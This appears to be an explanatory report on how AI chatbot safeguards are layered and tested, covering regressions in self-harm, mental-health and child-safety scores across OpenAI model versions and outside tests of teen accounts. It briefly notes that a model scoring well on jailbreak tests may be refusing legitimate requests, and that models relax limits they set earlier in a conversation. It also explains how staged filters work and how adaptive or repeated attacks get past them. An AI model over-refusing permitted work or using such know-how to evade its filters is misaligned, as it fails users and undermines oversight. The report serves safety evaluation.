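# Known weaknesses of safeguarded AI models: regressions in mental-health and child-safety settings, and adaptive attacks

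## What safeguards are and how they are tested

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a conversation. The breadth of what the model has learned makes it both useful and risky. A model that can explain how viruses spread may help someone misuse a virus, and a model that can console a grieving user may also go along with a suicidal user. Developers therefore add safeguards, which include any training, filters, product settings or account rules intended to stop a model from giving harmful help.

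Researchers and developers have documented two weaknesses of these safeguards. A new version of a model sometimes protects people in distress and minors less well than the version it replaces. Filters that stop every attack in a prepared test often fail against an attacker who sees what gets blocked and adjusts the attack. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report their own safety tests of a model. A score in a system card usually covers only part of the product that people use.

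### The layers

The innermost layer is safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse or to respond safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that includes deliberate attacks, so that the model learns to keep responding safely under pressure. For biology, OpenAI ran this training separately from the training of its filters to "decorrelate" the two. This helps because if the model and the filter each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, compared with 10% if they make the same mistakes.

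A developer can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which is much quicker to change than retraining the model. Shortly before releasing its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic added language to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product, telling the model not to describe self-harm as effective even when the user does.

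A filter is a separate classifier that reads the user's input, the model's output or the model's internal activity, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Running a large classifier on everything would be slow and expensive, so developers tend to filter in stages. In Anthropic's filter against hacking, a small probe first screens all traffic using the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it generates a reply. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older and less capable Claude model then answers the blocked request. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model to assess them. In higher-risk uses, it also monitors activations and pauses the reply partway through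 while a further check runs.

Filters can be separated from the model, as Anthropic's product line shows. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The filters described so far look for weapons and hacking. For conversations about self-harm or violence, OpenAI describes a different safeguard around the model, called safety context, that combines warning signs from several conversations.

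Product protections depend on who the user is. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the signals include the times of day the person uses the product, the age of the account and the age the user gave at signup. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users with an estimated age below 18 or a stated age of 13 to 17 in a separate version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists its features: stricter limits on sensitive content, reminders to take a break, quiet hours that parents can set, and notifications to parents in "limited high-risk situations". However, a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult gets none of the automatic protections, and a parent who has not linked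 an account gets no notification.

The outermost layer is account enforcement. When an account's behaviour crosses a risk threshold for biological, chemical or cyber misuse, OpenAI may review the account automatically or by hand, move it to stricter blocking, cut off some capabilities or ban it. Because enforcement is based on a pattern of behaviour, it can catch a user whose individual messages all look acceptable, but only after the model has answered at least some of them.

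### What a developer's test covers

Most safety scores in system cards measure only the inner layers. OpenAI runs its main benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. Anthropic does much the same, but reports each result twice, once for the bare model and once with the consumer product's system prompt.

| Developer | Test | What surrounds the model |
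|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benchmarks of challenging prompts | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Main jailbreak tests | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Ambiguous self-harm and violence scenarios | Nothing in one run, safety context in another |
| OpenAI | Tests for users under 18 | Under-18 protections |
| OpenAI | Red-teaming of biology and cyber safeguards | The safeguards under test |
| Anthropic | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm | Nothing in one run, the system prompt in another |
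| Anthropic | Automated attacks on hacking safeguards | The safeguards under test |

(Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or models try to make a system fail.)

Results can differ greatly depending on which layer is tested. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases as a bare model and in 94% with the system prompt. The 60% figure is relevant to a company that builds its own app on the model and writes no safety instructions, and the 94% figure to a person using claude.ai.

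A bare-model score therefore often understates the safety of the full product. It also does not test the outer layers, which can fail too. OpenAI's under-18 tests run with the protections already switched on, so they do not measure how often age prediction recognises a teenager. A benchmark of replies also does not measure whether a warning reaches a parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested these warnings on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and reported receiving no alerts.

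The usual test result is a safe-response rate, the share of responses that a grader, normally another language model, finds within the developer's policy. A developer can raise this rate by making the model refuse more, so both companies also count refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI cautions that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

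### The person in distress and the attacker

These safeguards affect both vulnerable users and attackers. Vulnerable users may be lonely, suicidal, psychotic or young, and they are not trying to get around the safeguards. Anthropic notes in an account of its user wellbeing measures that some people turn to chatbots for emotional support. These people say whatever they would say to a friend. Attackers want help that the safeguards are meant to prevent, and they learn from every refusal.

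The main worry for vulnerable users is a regression, a fall in measured safety from one model or product version to the next. Suppose a chatbot points 97 of 100 despairing test users towards human help, and its successor, though better at everything else, does so for only 91. The people affected by that six-point drop cannot notice it. Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Fable 5 and its twin Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and left fixing the model itself to later releases.

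A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might present a forbidden question as a scene for a novel. A jailbreak that works for many different forbidden requests is called universal, and it is much more useful to an attacker because it does not need to be redesigned for each request. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the input against the particular defence in place, using that defence's responses. If a filter blocks the novel scene, the attacker works out which part of the message triggered the block, changes that part and tries again. Testers report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which the attack works within a set number of attempts.

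Developers can test for either problem with prompts fixed in advance. In such a static test, every model might receive the same 500 messages, including one from a teenager who has started skipping meals, and a model's replies do not affect the next message. Static tests are cheap and repeatable, and they allow a clean comparison between models. They can also test resistance to jailbreaks. For its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its ordinary safety tests and graded the replies.

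In a simulated-user test, another model plays the user and responds to what the chatbot says. The simulated user might be a student who asks for help with a timetable, mentions not having slept, and then confides more or withdraws depending on how the chatbot reacts. At Anthropic, policy experts describe the persona, its aims and its tactics, and a Claude model writes the user's messages from that description. OpenAI runs similar tests, which it calls dynamic, for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot).

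All of these measurements are offline, meaning they use prepared material and happen before release. Online measurements use real traffic, often to compare two live versions.

A fixed set of prompts can miss regressions and adaptive attacks for much the same reason, because nobody wrote the dangerous message in advance. When a person is in distress, the danger often emerges over the course of the conversation. OpenAI says that in its self-harm and violence scenarios, typically no single message reveals the intent, which becomes clear only from the context. A fixed test also includes only known attacks, so it can miss new ones that an attacker devises. In a 2025 study of twelve defences, new attacks defeated most of them.

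### Many tries

Even a low failure rate adds up. Let p be the probability that a safeguard fails on one try, and suppose that tries are independent. The safeguard holds on one try with probability 1 − p and on all of n tries with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries and a 95% chance in 300. Reducing the chance per try to 0.1% lowers the chance over 300 tries to 26%, but an attacker who makes 3,000 tries still has a 95% chance.

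A safeguard that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-prompt test without a failure. With the usual 95% confidence, a perfect score on such a test therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 1%, and only for prompts like those in the test.

Some testers score a model over repeated attempts. For jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way against prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, those rates would correspond to only about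 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and when it doesn't hold, the formula can overstate or understate the danger. A 1% failure rate may mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other ninety-nine never do. In that case, repeating the same request gains nothing, and the formula overstates the danger. It understates the danger from an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failed attempt, so that p rises.

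In conversations with vulnerable users, the chance that a reply fails also seems to rise as the conversation goes on. Anthropic found that the bare Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations (±14 points). If each reply failed independently at the single-message rate, the share of conversations without a failure would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies. Part of the gap may come from grading, since "appropriate" is a different standard from "harmless". But Anthropic's reviewers, reading transcripts from several areas of risk, also saw the model relax limits it had set earlier in the same conversation.

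Companies also calculate safety scores differently. Anthropic reports the percentage of conversations without any failure, while OpenAI's dynamic tests measure the percentage of individual messages that are safe. If failures were independent, a model that is safe on 99% of messages would get through only 82% of 20-reply conversations without a failure. Comparing the two companies' percentages therefore doesn't show which model is safer.

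The formula also helps explain why developers use several layers. Training and filters lower p, while account enforcement limits n by stopping people who keep trying. OpenAI adds that one leaked answer is rarely enough to complete a biological weapon, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans still hinder the attacker even when one layer fails once. This argument is reasonable for weapons but less reassuring for someone in a crisis, where a single bad reply may come at the worst moment.

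### Tests built from old failures

Developers like difficult tests because a test on which every model scores 99% cannot show improvement. The natural source of difficult cases is the current model's mistakes. Because of this selection, the current model is bound to score low on the test, and its successor looks better than it would on fresh cases.

Suppose that model A mishandles 200 of 10,000 messages from distressed users, a failure rate of 2%, and the developer turns those 200 messages into a test. Model A scores 0% on it, or a little more if its replies vary from run to run. Model B also fails on 2% of all messages, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it passes about 98% of the test. Users are no safer with B, because its overall failure rate is the same. If B shared half of A's mistakes, it would score 50%, which would still look like a large improvement.

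When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, the safe-response rate on its new mental-health test rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI noted that it had built the test around cases its existing models handled badly and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The static jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra were built similarly, using prompts from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and the gap was larger. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI describes the older models' low scores as expected. Some of that gap is surely real progress, since Astra also did better against adaptive attackers not included in its training, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much safer Astra is in ordinary use.

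As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts in the static jailbreak set from an attacker model that it had kept out of Astra's training. This guards against the possibility that Astra has merely learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, but it does not remove the selection effect, because the prompts still targeted the older models.

The selection effect makes model B look better than it is, but the worse problem for anyone looking for regressions is that it hides them. A regression is a case that model A handled well and B gets wrong, and a test made only of A's failures contains no such cases. B could fail on 500 of the 9,800 messages that A answered safely, and the test would miss all of them. To find these failures, a developer has to sample new cases without regard to how A did on them, and run both models on them.

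## Developers' tests of one model version against the next

A test built from cases that one model failed cannot show what the next model has newly broken. Once that next model passes most of the cases, the test can detect regressions in later models. OpenAI has run such tests on each new ChatGPT model since 2025. The results include several regressions and a number of large improvements, often in the same release. One regression tripled the failure rate on a self-harm test.

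This section relies mostly on OpenAI's documents because the company retests older models whenever it releases a new one and publishes the scores side by side for each type of harm.

### How OpenAI scores a new version

OpenAI bases its standard test on difficult conversations from real ChatGPT traffic, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. The earlier turns are fixed, and the new model writes only the final reply, which another model grades against OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. The new model therefore has to break the pattern those replies set.

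In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) added tests with simulated users to the static tests. The simulated users are adversarial, and the grader judges every reply instead of just the last. If only the fifth of a chatbot's ten replies broke the rules, grading the last reply would pass the conversation, while grading all ten would record 90% of the replies as compliant.

Four of OpenAI's categories concern minors or people in distress. "Mental health" covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI tests self-harm and emotional reliance separately. "Sexual/minors" covers sexual content involving minors, and is separate from the tests OpenAI runs for users under 18.

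The model that grades the replies makes mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations. For GPT-5.2, it attributed failures on self-harm prompts with images to the grader. Both corrections concern low scores. A grader that overlooks bad replies produces high scores, which give a developer little reason to read the transcripts.

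*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, an academic paper by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, gives some evidence of how reliable such graders are. Experts reviewed a sample of an automated judge's verdicts on simulated conversations, and the majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The benchmark covers topics ranging from learning to privacy, so the figure does not apply directly to OpenAI's narrower question of whether a reply breaks a policy.

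Grading errors can understate a regression as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies and misses 20% of bad ones. If the measured failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, the true rate would have risen about sixfold, from about 1.7% to 10.1%. A grader would produce a false regression if it erred more often on the new model than on the old one, for instance because it misread the new model's writing style.

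The commentator thezvi, reviewing GPT-5.5's results in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the mental-health scores and pointed out that they measure only policy violations. Even with a perfect grader, such scores would not show whether a reply that follows every rule is of any use to the person who receives it.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

ChatGPT's "Instant" models are fast and were its everyday models for most of this period. Each row below compares a new version with the one before it, using both scores from the same document. Higher scores are safer. Mental health and emotional reliance scores come from static tests up to December 2025 and from simulated users after that.

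| New version | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm, static | Self-harm, simulated user | Sexual/minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 update | 0.273 to 0.926 | 0.507 to 0.976 | 0.874 to 0.933 (intent), 0.805 to 0.890 (instructions) | – | 0.906 to 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.944 to 0.883 | 0.986 to 0.945 | 0.893 to 0.909 (intent), 0.943 to 0.950 (instructions) | – | 0.961 to 0.957 |
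| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.883 to 0.995 | 0.945 to 0.938 | 0.925 to 0.938 | – | 0.957 to 0.935 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 1.000 to 0.985 | 0.952 to 0.992 | 0.923 to 0.895 | 0.920 to 0.911 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 1.000 to 0.999 | 0.995 to 0.963 | 0.884 to 0.878 | 0.924 to 0.913 | 0.845 to 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.996 to 0.981 | 0.965 to 0.988 | 0.844 to 0.875 | 0.839 to 0.852 | 0.829 to 0.991 |
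| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.981 to 0.991 | 0.988 to 0.989 | 0.875 to 0.937 | 0.852 to 0.967 | 0.991 to 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.991 to 0.981 | 0.989 to 0.961 | 0.937 to 0.934 | 0.967 to 0.901 | 0.939 to 0.922 |

The series starts with OpenAI's October 3, 2025 update, on which it worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The company said the update cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. The jump on the mental-health test is larger, partly because of how OpenAI selected the cases.

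GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, followed in November and lost some of the gain. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental-health test and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. The model still did far better on both than the version ChatGPT's users had in August 2025.

The slower model released alongside it, GPT-5.1 Thinking, reasons before it answers, and its scores changed differently. Its mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684, but it still gave an unacceptable reply in almost a third of the test cases. Its score on sexual content involving minors fell from 0.953 to 0.901, which means its failure rate roughly doubled. OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" for this model in harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, and did not discuss the category involving minors separately.

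A month later, OpenAI had reversed most of the decline in mental-health scores. In the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on mental health, and GPT-5.2 Thinking rose to 0.915. The Thinking model's score on emotional reliance rose from 0.785 to 0.955. The Instant model's score on sexual content involving minors fell from 0.957 to 0.935. OpenAI reported that this model also refused fewer requests for sexual text in general, but said its testing suggested that the change did not extend to content involving minors. A fall of about two points on a test of this kind is too small to show otherwise.

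OpenAI intended GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, to give fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. The model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both the static and the simulated-user test, and OpenAI called both changes regressions. Its score for disallowed sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866. OpenAI gave no separate score for content involving minors. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, the model scored 10.1 points lower on emergency triage, mainly because it was worse at judging when to ask for more context before referring someone to care. It improved in other areas, most visibly on requests for help with nonviolent crime, where its score rose from 0.832 to 0.921.

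The card compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it provides no evidence on whether the drive for fewer caveats contributed to the drop in self-harm safety.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking improved on self-harm by a statistically significant margin and beat earlier models on every simulated-user test of mental health. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored lower on self-harm (0.959, down from 0.987) and on sexual content involving minors (0.941, down from 0.966). OpenAI judged the two models on par and said that regressions in most categories were not statistically significant, but did not name those categories.

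### Small falls that add up

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) marks which changes between the old and new models were statistically significant, using an exact paired McNemar test. The test considers only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails, and calculates how likely coin tosses would be to produce a split at least as uneven. If the new model did worse on 12 of 20 such prompts, the change would not count as significant, because coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

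By this standard, GPT-5.5 Instant was significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and on disallowed sexual content. The score on sexual content involving minors also fell, from 0.845 to 0.810, but the drop was not statistically significant, and OpenAI described the two models as comparable in that category.

That description fits the last step but leaves out the steps before it. The same table contains four consecutive Instant models, all scored for that document:

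| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual/minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Failure rate | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |

The failure rate grew two and a half times over three releases. A developer that compares each model only with the one it replaces can miss a steady increase in failures, because each increase is too small to stand out.

Judging whether this decline was real requires the number of prompts, which OpenAI does not give. The scores are consistent with a set of about 115, in which case the last model passed four fewer prompts than the one before it and about 13 fewer than the first. Chance could easily explain a difference of four, but it is unlikely to explain 13 unless the first and last models' results differed on at least a third of the prompts. The decline was therefore probably real, though readers cannot confirm this without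 the individual results.

Some categories have even fewer prompts. In August 2026, the scores for extremism were 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. On a test that small, a finding of "no statistically significant difference" does not rule out a sizeable regression.

For the categories that got worse, OpenAI applied a further safeguard in ChatGPT against graphic erotic content, and restricted sexual content and gore more tightly for users it believed to be under 18. The scores for the model alone do not reflect either protection.

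The decline also did not last. An update later in May raised the score on sexual content involving minors from 0.829 to 0.991. An update in June raised the simulated-user self-harm score from 0.852 to 0.967, but lowered the score on sexual content involving minors to 0.939. The two increases are among the largest in the series.

### The August 2026 regression

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, for paying subscribers, and of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the document that accompanied the change, reports that Sol's score on the simulated-user self-harm test fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant regression.

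A fall of 6.6 points sounds modest. Seen from the other side, the share of the model's messages that broke the rules went from 3.3% to 9.9%, which is three times as many. Using the formula for repeated tries, and treating 20 messages in a conversation as independent, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.967^20 ≈ 49% for the old model

1 − 0.901^20 ≈ 88% for the new one.

These percentages are far too high for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, because the test uses hard cases, simulates users who push the model towards a violation, and leaves out the safeguards around the model. Most people never have a conversation like those in the test, and many who mention self-harm do so in plainer terms.

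Violations are probably not independent either, because a model that has misread a user's state in one message is likely to misread it in the next. In the extreme case, the new model would fail on every message in 9.9% of conversations and on none in the rest, so 9.9% of conversations would contain a violation rather than 88%. OpenAI publishes only the average over messages, which is consistent with both figures. That average triples in either case, but about nine times as many people would get a bad reply if violations were independent.

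Luna also regressed, scoring 0.911 on the same test (a failure rate of 8.9%), but OpenAI discussed only Sol's decline. On emotional reliance, Sol's failure rate rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a larger relative increase than for self-harm, though OpenAI treated the two models as comparable there. Scores on the static self-harm test barely changed, from 0.937 for the old model to 0.934 for Sol, so a developer who ran only static tests would have seen no problem.

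The June version is also a high baseline. GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the May update scored between 0.816 and 0.852 on the same simulated-user test. Sol scored 0.901, lower than the June version it replaced but higher than any model ChatGPT's everyday users had in the spring.

### Why scores from different cards do not join up

The table of the series above compares only neighbours, and deliberately so. It would be natural to copy each model's score from its own card into one long line and look for a trend, but the line would be wrong. OpenAI has given the same named model very different scores at different times:

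| Model and test | Scores, in order of publication |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (August 2025 version), emotional reliance | 0.507 in October 2025, 0.688 in November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, static self-harm | 0.925 in December 2025, 0.874 in March 2026, 0.836 in May 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, simulated-user self-harm | 0.920 in March 2026, 0.976 in May 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, simulated-user self-harm | 0.911 in March 2026, 0.924 in May 2026, 0.816 in August 2026 |
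| GPT-5.5 Instant, simulated-user self-harm | 0.913 in May 2026, 0.839 in August 2026 |

In the August document, which gives both models the same self-harm safety test, the score improved from 0.816 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the 0.911 in GPT-5.3 Instant's own card from March would wrongly suggest a slight decline.

OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Once models start to pass a set of test cases, the developer has good reason to replace it with harder ones, and older models then score lower without having changed. OpenAI also takes its comparison scores from the latest version of each earlier model, so a name such as "GPT-5.3 Instant" may refer to slightly different systems in different documents.

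Rescoring can also erase an earlier result. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its update had improved responses to users who express an intent to harm themselves, from 0.874 to 0.933. When it retested the same two versions for the November addendum, both scored 0.893. The much larger gain on mental health was almost unchanged in the retest (0.251 to 0.944). A change of about 0.06 in one card, whether an improvement or a regression, deserves less confidence than its three decimal places suggest.

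### What happened with real users

OpenAI responds to the regressions in offline tests with results from live use. Before a full launch, it gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their conversations with those of users who still have the old one (an A/B test). The company said that it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" for self-harm in these tests of GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. It said the same of mental health and emotional reliance for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol.

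Both results can be correct because the offline test measures the bare model in something close to a worst case, while online measurement covers ordinary conversations. If a model gets worse only when a long conversation has already gone wrong, the decline will not appear in most live traffic. Online measurement has the advantage of capturing user behavior that no test author foresaw.

The November 2025 addendum contains the most informative comparison because OpenAI gave the direction of each online result and how confident it was in that result. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the offline test showed a regression on mental health, while the online measurement showed a slight improvement with low confidence. On emotional reliance, both showed a regression, though the online result had low confidence. The clearest disagreement was on emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 Thinking, whose offline score fell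 from 0.812 to 0.785 while the online measurement showed an improvement with high confidence. An offline decline therefore does not reliably mean that live users are worse off.

Most of those online results were low-confidence. OpenAI explained that undesirable responses are extremely rare and its A/B tests are relatively small, so the estimates have "wide error bars".

In an invented but plausible example, the old model gives one seriously bad reply about self-harm in every 100,000 replies of all kinds, and the new model gives three. If each group of users receives 200,000 replies, OpenAI should expect about two bad replies from the old model and six from the new one. Two identical models would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time, so OpenAI could not reliably distinguish the tripling from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI would need roughly 700,000 replies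 in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a 50% increase, it would need about 8 million in each group.

ChatGPT has enough traffic for a large enough test, with more than a billion people using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Running that test before launch, though, exposes many people to a model whose safety is in doubt. OpenAI says that it continues to measure after launch, when the sample is large enough, but by then everyone has the new model.

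At this scale, an increase too small for an A/B test to detect can still affect many people. In the invented example, the new model would give 20,000 more bad replies per billion.

The August document and the cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant give neither the number of conversations examined online nor an error bar. Without these figures, "no increase observed" could mean either that OpenAI had ruled out all but a tiny rise or that its test could not have detected a tripling. In all three documents, OpenAI also promises to investigate the difference between the offline and online results. The online evidence is a reason not to read the August regression as a tripling of harm to users, but it is too vague to show that there was no harm.

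To test GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations between users and the previous model, deleted the final reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader then labelled the results. This method tests the new model on many realistic conversations without exposing users to it. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its policy on harassment, or about one violation in 2,100 replies, before any other safeguard was applied.

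Because the new model writes only one reply, this method cannot show whether the model would cause a conversation to deteriorate over many turns, which is what the simulated-user tests look for. The estimates are also biased. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite replies in the model's own past conversations, the violation rates differed from those in the original traffic, and OpenAI called the pipeline "still experimental". In earlier research, the company could predict whether rates would rise very significantly, but the method would probably also miss a modest regression in a rare kind of conversation.

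### GPT-6 and later

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations, with significant gains in the ambiguous self-harm and violence scenarios.

This is good evidence that the decline did not continue, but weaker evidence of a full recovery, because the comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had regressed. On the self-harm test, a model could match Sol's score of 0.901 and still be well below the 0.967 that GPT-5.5 Instant reached in June.

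In the simulated-user tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the cheaper models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed comparably to their GPT-5.6 counterparts. None of the differences were statistically significant, so OpenAI did not report a measurable recovery for either model. Luna also scored somewhat lower than its predecessor on sexual content involving minors, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

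OpenAI has updated its models several times since, so none of these scores applies to the current ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) covers new versions of both models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026) covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed on November 17, 2026.

Besides the simulated users, the October documents include MentalHealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released openly. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and conversations with people who are supporting someone else. It measures whether a reply is helpful as well as safe, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's scores count only policy violations. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can also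 run the same cases on successive models instead of depending on the developer's choice of comparison.

### Other developers

Anthropic, which reported regressions of its own with Claude Fable 5, scores whole conversations, which is closer to what a user experiences than OpenAI's average over messages. But this method needs many more conversations to be precise. Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt scored 60%, with a margin of 14 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the test used roughly 50 conversations. The difference between two models tested this way would have a margin of about 20 points, so the test could not reliably detect a drop from 60% to 45% in a successor. The 34-point gain from adding the system prompt is large enough to trust.

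In 2025 Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automated safety measures, scoring 4.1% worse for replies to text and 9.6% worse for replies to images. Each figure combines many kinds of harm, so the results don't show whether the additional violations concerned suicidal users, minors or something else.

An outside organisation can compare how fast different developers' models are improving by running the same test on all of them, a comparison that cannot be made from developers' own documents. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, dating from May 2024 to July 2026, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and assessed 14 kinds of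 behaviour.

Transluce found that newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes did poorly in less clear-cut situations, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use their chatbots for mental health support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave the group special access to study how the bare interfaces that most testers use differ from the consumer apps.

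The regressions in OpenAI's cards are compatible with a general improvement over two years. ChatGPT's scores on self-harm and mental health were much higher in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, after a series of gains and partial losses. Transluce's evaluation included no models released after July 2026, so it did not cover the August versions of GPT-5.6.

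## Outside tests of chatbots with teenagers' accounts

Most scores in system cards measure how a model replies to a prepared conversation. But teenagers use the model through a product, with an account that has a stated age, default settings and sometimes a link to a parent. Outside organisations can test that product without the developer's help by registering accounts as teenagers and writing what a teenager in trouble might write.

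The most detailed test of this kind is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), run by the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy organisation concerned with young people and technology. On October 7, 2026, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on all six of the company's tests for under-18 users. The results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the institute and OpenAI counted different things as failures.

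### The same prompts before and after launch

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings, not a separate model. Before OpenAI launched it on August 18, 2026, the institute ran its full set of tests on teenage accounts between July 13 and August 17. After the launch, the institute checked that its accounts had the new features, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts between August 25 and September 28. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly.

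The crisis test used 390 different prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists who treat children and adolescents decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and recorded what help each reply offered.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
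| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

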